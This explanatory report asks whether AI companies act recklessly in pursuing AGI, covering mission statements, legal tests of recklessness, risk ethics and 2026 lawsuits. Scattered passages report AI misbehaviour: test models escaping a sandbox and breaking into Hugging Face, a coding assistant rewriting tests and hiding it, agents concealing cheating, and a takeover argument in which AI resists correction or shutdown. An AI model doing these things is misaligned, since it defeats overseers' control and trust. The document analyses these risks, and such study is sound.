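# Is it reckless for AI companies to pursue artificial general intelligence?

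## What do AI developers say they are trying to build?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several of the largest AI companies in the United States and China say they are trying to build it, and some want to build AI that is even more capable. There is no agreed test for whether they have succeeded.

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two conditions. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step. A chess program that beats every grandmaster fails the first condition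 because it can do nothing else. A single system that could draft contracts, keep a firm's accounts and analyse a laboratory's data from a short instruction would be well on its way to meeting both.

### Other basic terms

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. No human player can now beat the best chess programs, and a superintelligence would have the same advantage over people in mathematics, engineering, persuasion and most other things at once. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how smart such systems become relative to people. The company adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

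A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The term covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not a firm that builds a customer-service app on one of their models. Few companies can afford to train frontier models. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the computing, for its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

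*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to make some software pass its tests. An aligned agent would fix the software, but a misaligned one might instead rewrite the tests so that they always pass.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither company knew about this at first, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail. The incident was a small-scale example of the behaviour that worries people. A full loss of control would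 be an episode like this that nobody could stop.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. One generation of models finds better training methods, and the next is trained with them and does the same research faster or better. OpenAI is trying to build part of this loop. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, list an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's three main goals (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they think AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Part of their reason is safety, since alignment is itself a hard research problem and they believe people will need AI's help to solve it.

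### The companies' goals in their own words

OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba explicitly name AGI as a goal. Meta now speaks of superintelligence. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI word their missions differently but treat AGI, or something close to it, as where their research is heading.

OpenAI has gone furthest in making AGI a formal mission. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and nearly the same wording appears in its Charter, in the public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June, and on the home page of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the for-profit company's board. Read strictly, the mission commits OpenAI to an outcome without specifying who builds AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI said it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this.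 By 2026 the company was describing its ambitions less modestly. Besides the automated researcher, Altman and Pachocki want to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The mission statement does not mention AGI, though the laboratory's founders set out to build general AI in 2010. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), by the laboratory's researchers, says that AGI could arrive within the coming years. It treats AGI as something to prepare for, and plainly also as something the laboratory hopes to build.

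Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science fiction. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he prefers "powerful AI". The system he describes goes beyond what the Charter's definition requires. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks at a time, and run in millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

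Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in early 2024 that the company's long-term vision was to build general intelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he went further, saying Meta would bring everyone a superintelligent system that helps them pursue their own aims. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying its purpose was to understand the universe. He describes AGI as the means of doing so.

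The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it aims to unravel the mystery of AGI, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's destination. Alibaba has a large business in online shopping and cloud computing, and its corporate mission is to make it easy to do business. But its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the primary objective of the company's AI work. That September, he called the arrival of AGI a certainty and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

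These differences are easy to overstate. A company that says it only expects AGI is still helping to bring it about if it trains some of the most capable general models in the world, and none of these companies claims to be uninvolved.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI has put more about its aims on record than its rivals have, some of it in documents with legal weight, and over the years it has revised much of what it wrote. The Charter is the exception. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. (Simon Willison is a programmer who writes about AI on his blog.)

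In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stages of AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

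This is a remarkable promise for a company to make, but a vague one. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned or estimate its chances of success. In practice, OpenAI would make both judgements, and it would have a commercial incentive to decide against the rival.

OpenAI's tax filings describe its mission differently. As a charity, the OpenAI nonprofit sends the US tax authority, the IRS, a yearly return that includes a line on its mission, which the IRS can use to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted the wording for each year from 2016 to 2024.

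| Return for | What OpenAI changed in the mission line |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Removed the sentence about working within a larger community and sharing plans |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Made the mission building "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; the company would now develop safe AI itself |
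| 2022 | Added "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI's mission statement included the word "safely" only in 2022 and 2023, according to the wordings listed in a Fortune article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The article also says the word was in every filing before 2024, but its list shows the word only in those two years. Versions before 2022 used the phrase "safe AI technology", so every version before 2024 mentioned safety in some form.

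OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still includes the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI dropped that phrase and the word "safely" from its 2024 return, which Altman signed in November 2025. A month earlier, the company had agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure as a more conventional for-profit business.

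Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and interprets it in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. The evidence for that reading is mixed. The new sentence is almost identical to the mission in the Charter, which OpenAI had used publicly since 2018. The same 2024 return still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's activities. According to Gioino, OpenAI says it rephrased the mission to serve the same goal, which it planned to reach primarily by attempting to build safe AGI.

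On the other side, OpenAI had explicitly included safety in an earlier statement of its mission. Its 2020 filing quotes an agreement with investors that gives the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger. The restructuring terms require the for-profit company's board to consider only the mission when it decides on safety and security, and the mission no longer mentions safety. The deletion is weak evidence of what OpenAI intends, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

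For some years OpenAI also had a commercial reason to define AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a more precise definition than the Charter's. Willison traces how the terms changed. A 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim of AGI. On April 27, 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

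One day earlier, OpenAI had published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It keeps the mission sentence and has five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the promise to stop competing, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The closest statement to that promise is that OpenAI expects it will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman does not say what would trigger this collaboration, and he does not offer to give way to anyone.

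Altman also commits to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he gives no reason for leaving the promise out. OpenAI did not withdraw the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in August 2026, four months after the principles appeared. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI considers itself bound by the promise.

Press coverage of the new principles, such as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, also correctly pointed out that mentions of AGI fell from twelve in the Charter to two in the principles, although the principles are roughly twice as long. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI had become less concerned with AGI, but the count is misleading. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki used the acronym six times and wrote of a "post-AGI world". The statement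 of November 2026 doesn't use it at all, but uses "superintelligence", a word absent from the Charter, seven times. OpenAI's vocabulary changes from one document to the next, and its ambition, if it has changed at all, has grown.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might look back on the release as the moment AGI arrived, and ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

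OpenAI itself was more careful, and Business Standard noted that it made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. In the launch text, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the company repeated its mission and presented the release as a step towards it. At the briefing, a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

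Astra's launch results were uneven when measured against the Charter's definition. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with many steps. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, it scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent under the standard rules, which erase that reasoning. The organisation that runs the test said that the higher figure did not prove AGI. On these results, Astra can do a great deal of skilled work alone but still often fails at long office tasks. Whether it outperforms people at "most" valuable work depends on how one counts the work.

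If Brockman is even roughly right about the date, the old promise in the Charter is now a practical matter. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the same week. A rival about as close to AGI as OpenAI would already meet the Charter's two-year test. OpenAI could then decline to step aside only by arguing that the rival was not value-aligned or not safety-conscious, or by treating the promise as lapsed.

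### The charge and the reply

Critics call the pursuit reckless because, they say, these companies are knowingly exposing everyone to a grave danger, one that some of their own leaders have warned of, for a goal the public never agreed to. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", the Cyprus Mail reported. Defenders answer that the benefits will be very large and that careful developers can keep the danger small. Many also argue that AGI is inevitable because too many companies and governments want it for any one developer's restraint to prevent it. They say a developer that stopped would only let someone less careful, or a rival country, take the lead. President Trump made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that any slowdown only benefits China.

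## What would make the pursuit of AGI reckless?

Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial risk without being able to justify it. This definition comes from criminal law, which has to be precise because people can be imprisoned for recklessness, and it also works well as a test of the moral charge. A critic of the AI companies therefore has to show more than that AGI is dangerous. Surgeons, test pilots and firefighters all take serious risks, and few people call them reckless.

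### The elements of recklessness

The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, published in 1962. Many US states have borrowed from it. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and when doing so is "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. A "person" can be a corporation. A critic who calls an AI company reckless in this sense has to establish every part of the definition.

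The risk must be substantial. The Code sets no minimum percentage, but the "nature and degree" of the risk both count, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a city can qualify even though the same chance of scratching a parked car would not.

The person must also be aware of the risk. A driver who runs a red light meets this condition only if they saw the light. Someone can worry about a danger and spend money on reducing it, yet still disregard the remaining risk by going ahead. Because recklessness requires awareness, AI executives who have warned of catastrophe are easier to accuse of it than executives who never considered the possibility.

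Whether a risk is justifiable depends on its purpose and on the alternatives. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces the Code drafters' 1955 explanation that a surgeon can perform an operation that will very likely kill the patient without being reckless, if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. Surgeons also normally get the patient's consent. AI developers can also point to a good purpose, but critics argue that there is a safer course and that nobody has consented to the risk.

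The requirement of a gross deviation excludes ordinary misjudgements, but it is also the imprecise part of the definition. The drafters admitted that they could not word this value judgement without begging the question, and concluded that "the jury must evaluate the conduct and determine whether it should be condemned". Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether pursuing AGI is a gross deviation.

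Whether an act is reckless does not depend on its outcome. Someone who drives through a crowded market at a hundred miles an hour is reckless even if he hits nobody. AI companies therefore cannot disprove recklessness by pointing out that no catastrophe has happened yet, and a catastrophe would not by itself prove it.

### Negligence and strict liability

A person can be negligent without noticing a danger, if a reasonable person would have noticed it and taken more care. The best-known attempt to define how much care is enough comes from a lawsuit over a barge.

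In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke away from a Manhattan pier, drifted into a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat. But her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, and nobody was on board to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone there. He reasoned that it depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner is at fault for omitting the precaution if

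B < P × L.

Keeping an attendant aboard during working hours was cheap, and the wartime harbour was crowded and hurried, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

The formula becomes very demanding when everyone could die, because even a small reduction in P can justify a large expense. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. If a life is worth $1 million, which is far less than US regulators assume, the measure is worth up to $8 billion. An extra month of testing might well cost less. But nobody can measure P for advanced AI, or say how much a month of testing would reduce it, so a developer can make the inequality come out either way by choosing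 the numbers.

Strict liability does not require fault. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* sets out the usual US rule, which comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of accident law. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. One of the school's examples is a farmer who burns straw on his fields, where fires escape about one time in ten even with all reasonable precautions. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

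Under strict liability, people who do unusually dangerous things must pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were. A court could therefore make an AI company pay for a disaster without finding that the company had been reckless or even careless.

### When is it wrong to impose a risk on other people?

Most of the moral argument is about the word "unjustifiable", and moral philosophers disagree about what justifies putting others at risk. On an *expected-value* view, one multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the results and compares the total with that of the alternatives. On a *rights* or *consent* view, people have a claim not to be exposed to serious danger without their permission, and even a very high expected value does not cancel that claim. *Contractualists*, the best known of whom is T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject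 the principle behind an action. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up.

Häggström's paper begins with a case on which everyone agrees. You are in a taxi with two family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a one per cent chance of killing all four of you. You refuse, as you should under any of the theories.

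Now suppose that the driver is also the only engineer who can restart a stalled railway, and that a million travellers will each get home five minutes sooner if he jumps. Together they gain about nine and a half years, while the expected loss is 0.04 lives, or 1.6 years if each person in the taxi has another forty to live. If a minute saved counts the same as a minute of life lost, the expected-value view now favours the jump. On the consent view, the travellers' gains don't matter if the passengers refuse. The contractualist would also tell the driver to wait, because they would compare a passenger's one per cent chance of death with a single traveller's complaint about getting home five minutes late. But if the engineer were rushing to save one person from certain death, that person's complaint would be stronger than any passenger's, and a contractualist could favour the jump even if the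 passengers objected.

Each view has trouble with very large risks. Expected-value reasoning gives strange results when it combines tiny probabilities with enormous stakes. Häggström notes that if we count everyone who might live across galaxies in the future, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of global disaster (one in a million trillion trillion) can yield an expected death toll in the trillions. Crossing a street probably has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off such a disaster. He therefore gives these calculations great weight but does not think they are enough on their own to prohibit an action.

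The consent view has a different problem, which Häggström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. No large project can go ahead if everyone has a veto, but people without a veto have not really consented. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which voters understand the risk from AI.

Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before anyone knows who will be harmed, when each person may face only a small risk, or after someone has died. This disagreement matters less for human extinction than for most risks, because extinction would kill everyone. Nobody could call their own risk small on the grounds that the harm will probably fall on someone else.

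One could also choose a threshold for acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. His own was two per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a number separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent two per cent chance of ending humanity, the odds of surviving 35 releases would be slightly worse than even. Even if a company finds each model's risk tolerable, the combined risk may be more than it would accept.

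### Could the first nuclear test have ignited the atmosphere?

Like AI developers today, people on the US atomic bomb project went ahead with something that they thought might conceivably kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, which would release more heat, fuse more nitrogen and perhaps burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton, about it. The physicist Hans Bethe soon calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely.

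Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller then wrote a more detailed analysis. Such a fire spreads only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. They compared the energy nitrogen fusion would release with the energy the hot gas would radiate away. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the losses were larger at every temperature.

They did not consider the matter completely settled. Häggström quotes their last sentence, which calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations. He presents this as a doubt that remained when the project went ahead with Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945. But his own reference dates the report to 1946, so the sentence shows what three physicists still thought worth checking a year after the test. It is only indirect evidence of what the project's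 leaders had heard beforehand.

Those leaders and many of the project's physicists knew about the question, but the public didn't because the project was secret. Nobody asked the residents of New Mexico, let alone the rest of the world. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later rejected this story and said that ignition had been impossible. If Compton did use such a limit, it was not especially cautious, because a three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

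The leaders plainly knew the test was dangerous. Their justification for it had weakened, since Germany's surrender in May had ended the fear of a German bomb, and the war against Japan could not have justified any real chance of ending life on Earth. The defence therefore depends almost entirely on the risk not having been substantial, and the case for that is fairly strong. The physicists had raised the worst case themselves, they understood the relevant physics, and Bethe's calculation gave them a reason to expect a large margin of safety. On that evidence, going ahead was probably not reckless as far as ignition was concerned. It would look worse on a consent view, and somewhat worse on any view if the calculations available in July 1945 were much rougher than the later report.

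Häggström compares the Trinity test with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company reported that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating and gathering resources by itself, and added that more research was needed. This caveat sounds like the physicists', but they could use known laws to calculate a limit on what any explosion would do to the air. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable model will do, and rely mostly on testing, which can miss things. The physicists also had to answer the question only once, because the same calculation covered later bombs of the same kind, while AI developers face it again with each new model.

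### Are the developers' own warnings enough?

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks people have reason to be alarmed without any of this analysis, because leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that their work could kill everyone. In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres imagines a neighbour called Tom, an amateur chemist, who says that his latest experiment might help to cure cancer or might blow up the apartment block. Torres calls the police, who take away his equipment, and thinks we should respond to the AI leaders in the same way. Torres doubts that AGI will kill everyone but says this makes no difference, just as a passenger whose driver claims to have attached a bomb to the car should demand to get out whether or not they believe him.

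As a case for alarm, I think most readers would find this hard to resist.

A warning justifies an inquiry, but it does not establish recklessness. What should happen next depends on what the inquiry finds. The police in the story investigate before they confiscate anything. If they had found only vinegar and baking soda, Tom would have been guilty at most of frightening his neighbours.

It also matters whether the companies' leaders believe their own warnings. Häggström considers it untenable that they are unaware of the risk, given how often they have talked about it. If they are sincere, they meet the awareness requirement for recklessness, and going ahead reflects badly on them even if the danger isn't real. Someone who points a gun he believes is loaded at a stranger and pulls the trigger has done something terrible, even if the gun turns out to be empty. If the leaders exaggerate the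 danger to make their products sound powerful, the complaint against them is that they are deceiving people.

A warning can be mistaken in two ways. It can be false but reasonable to take seriously at the time, like Teller's worry that the atmosphere could ignite, before someone had done the calculation. It can also be baseless from the start, in which case there was never a substantial risk to disregard. Torres mentions earlier episodes in which scientists wrongly predicted the end of the world, and calls them irrelevant. They may be irrelevant to whether one should be alarmed, but they affect how much weight such warnings deserve as evidence.

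Torres also demands that companies show their systems to be "completely safe" or stop. No technology meets that standard, and recklessness requires a substantial risk. Häggström's version is easier to defend. He asks developers to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it.

If people treated executives' warnings as confessions, executives would learn to keep quiet. The public would then know less about the danger, which would be just as great.

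### The goal, the speed and the manner

People who call AI companies reckless may object to building AGI at all, to building it so quickly, or to building it with such poor safeguards. Those who object to the goal think that no realistic amount of care would be enough. Those who object to the speed may welcome AGI eventually, but believe that AI capabilities are advancing faster than researchers are learning to control them. The objection to poor safeguards is the narrowest, and a company could in principle meet it by properly containing and monitoring its tests, without changing its goal or schedule.

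Evidence for one of these objections may offer little support for the others. The July break-in at Hugging Face is direct evidence about how OpenAI ran its tests. It is also relevant to the objection about speed if haste caused the lapses. It is evidence against the goal of AGI itself only if even a careful developer could not have prevented the break-in, or could not prevent something similar with more capable models.

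The objections can also overlap. Häggström mainly criticizes companies for rushing ahead when they can't show that their models are safe. If nobody knows how to show this for a system more capable than people, his demand for better safety evidence is, for now, also a demand not to build one.

### How the law stands

A moral charge of recklessness differs from a legal finding, for which prosecutors or plaintiffs must prove a particular offence or claim against a particular defendant with admissible evidence. The lawsuits of 2026 are allegations, and most do not depend on recklessness.

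California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. It says that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it trains and experiments with models, and that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

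The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The court orders could have a real effect on a company of OpenAI's size, but the penalties would have little effect unless there were a very large number of violations.

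Neither ground requires the state to prove recklessness, though some of the allegations closely resemble its elements. "Knowingly" corresponds to awareness of the risk. For the nuisance claim, the state also argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, which concerns justification. California objects to how AI is being developed, not to the goal. In its complaint, the state describes AI's great potential for science, medicine and the economy, provided that companies develop it safely.

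OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misaligned behaviour (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that this effort included publishing independent reports and strengthening safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If other companies have the same problem, that is a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but a weaker defence of OpenAI's conduct. Hand dealt with a similar excuse in a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios, and held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

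The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot". Whatever the company knew beforehand, it could not plausibly claim ignorance of the danger if something similar happened again. No court had ruled on the state's claims when the suit became public.

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups filed a much broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, so their suit challenges the companies' goal and speed as well as how they pursue it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the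 companies' own warnings, much as Torres does, but also claims that the warnings are correct, so the groups have more to prove.

In a June 2026 suit, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", including disregard for the risk to human life. The case began over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, rather than over AGI. In September the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

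Legal scholars disagree about what should happen if an AI system causes a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others that they do not pay for. In a summary of his longer work, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says that current US law falls short because victims must prove negligence, and he favours strict liability instead. The law professor Keith Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, takes a similar view but acknowledges that this would not settle fears about human extinction. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable.

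In theory, courts could impose strict liability without a new statute by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. That would be a big step, because courts have not traditionally put writing software in the same category as blasting with dynamite. US judges have also tended to apply the category narrowly, often because they conclude that reasonable care can deal with the danger. People disagree about whether reasonable care can deal with catastrophic AI risk.

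In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead. He argues that it is flexible enough to cover the many ways a general-purpose model can do harm, and that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Under his proposal, if a model did something closely resembling a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different rules rather than a single one.

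Any of these rules would work poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can pay out only what it and its insurers have, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that investigates a danger and records what it finds creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so the threat of liability gives it a reason not to look. In The ALI Adviser, he calls tort liability "actively perverse" in this respect and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check on developers before harm occurs.

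## How dangerous is AGI, and what do its developers know about the danger?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists three serious risks from advanced AI: losing control of the systems, misuse of them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Most warnings of human extinction concern loss of control, as does most of the dispute over whether the risk is large enough to make pursuing AGI reckless. There is no accepted way to measure the risk of losing control, so people judge it from a theoretical argument, incidents involving weaker systems, and personal estimates that vary widely.

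### The argument for loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, stated the argument most starkly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Paul Christiano makes a related case but is less certain of the outcome. He helped invent a training method behind today's chatbots, and he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano (2026) summarized his reasoning in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He expanded on it that November in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). The reasoning is roughly as follows.

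1. Developers build superintelligence, perhaps quickly, because AI does the research that improves AI.
2. They cannot choose or check its aims precisely. They train the system until it performs well, and cannot read its aims off the result.
3. Its aims differ from what people intended. Training rewards high scores, so it can produce a system that pursues high scores, or something that merely went along with them.
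4. Such a system has a reason to take control, because people could otherwise correct it, retrain it or switch it off.
5. It is capable enough to succeed.
6. Nobody fixes the problem in time, because weaker systems do not reveal it or because the fixes that worked on them fail on stronger ones.

Soares often says that developers grow AI systems rather than build them in the usual sense. In an interview with Persuasion, he described a coding assistant that changed the tests instead of solving the problem. When users complained, it apologised, then did the same thing again and concealed it. Soares infers that the system in some sense knew what its users wanted and did something else.

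Steps 3 and 4 depend on how reinforcement learning works. An AI system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, including any behaviour that fooled the grader. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but the training process cannot distinguish undetected cheating from honest work. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, Christiano argued in Toronto that agents penalised for cheating sometimes learn to conceal it better. For a sufficiently capable system, even one with no hatred of people, the most reliable way to get a high score might be to control the grading and stop anyone from interfering.

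An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 lends some support to this part of the argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks, but it still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Score-seeking overrode its other training only in situations that looked like a test, so the experiment does not show that a model would pursue the same aim in everything it does.

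An argument with six steps can fail at any of them. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 26 per cent chance of being true. A critic who accepts five steps and is 90 per cent sure that the other fails still faces a 10 per cent risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped it would be much lower in practice. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who tried to stop them as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense would not necessarily cause extinction, though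 he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

### What happened at Hugging Face

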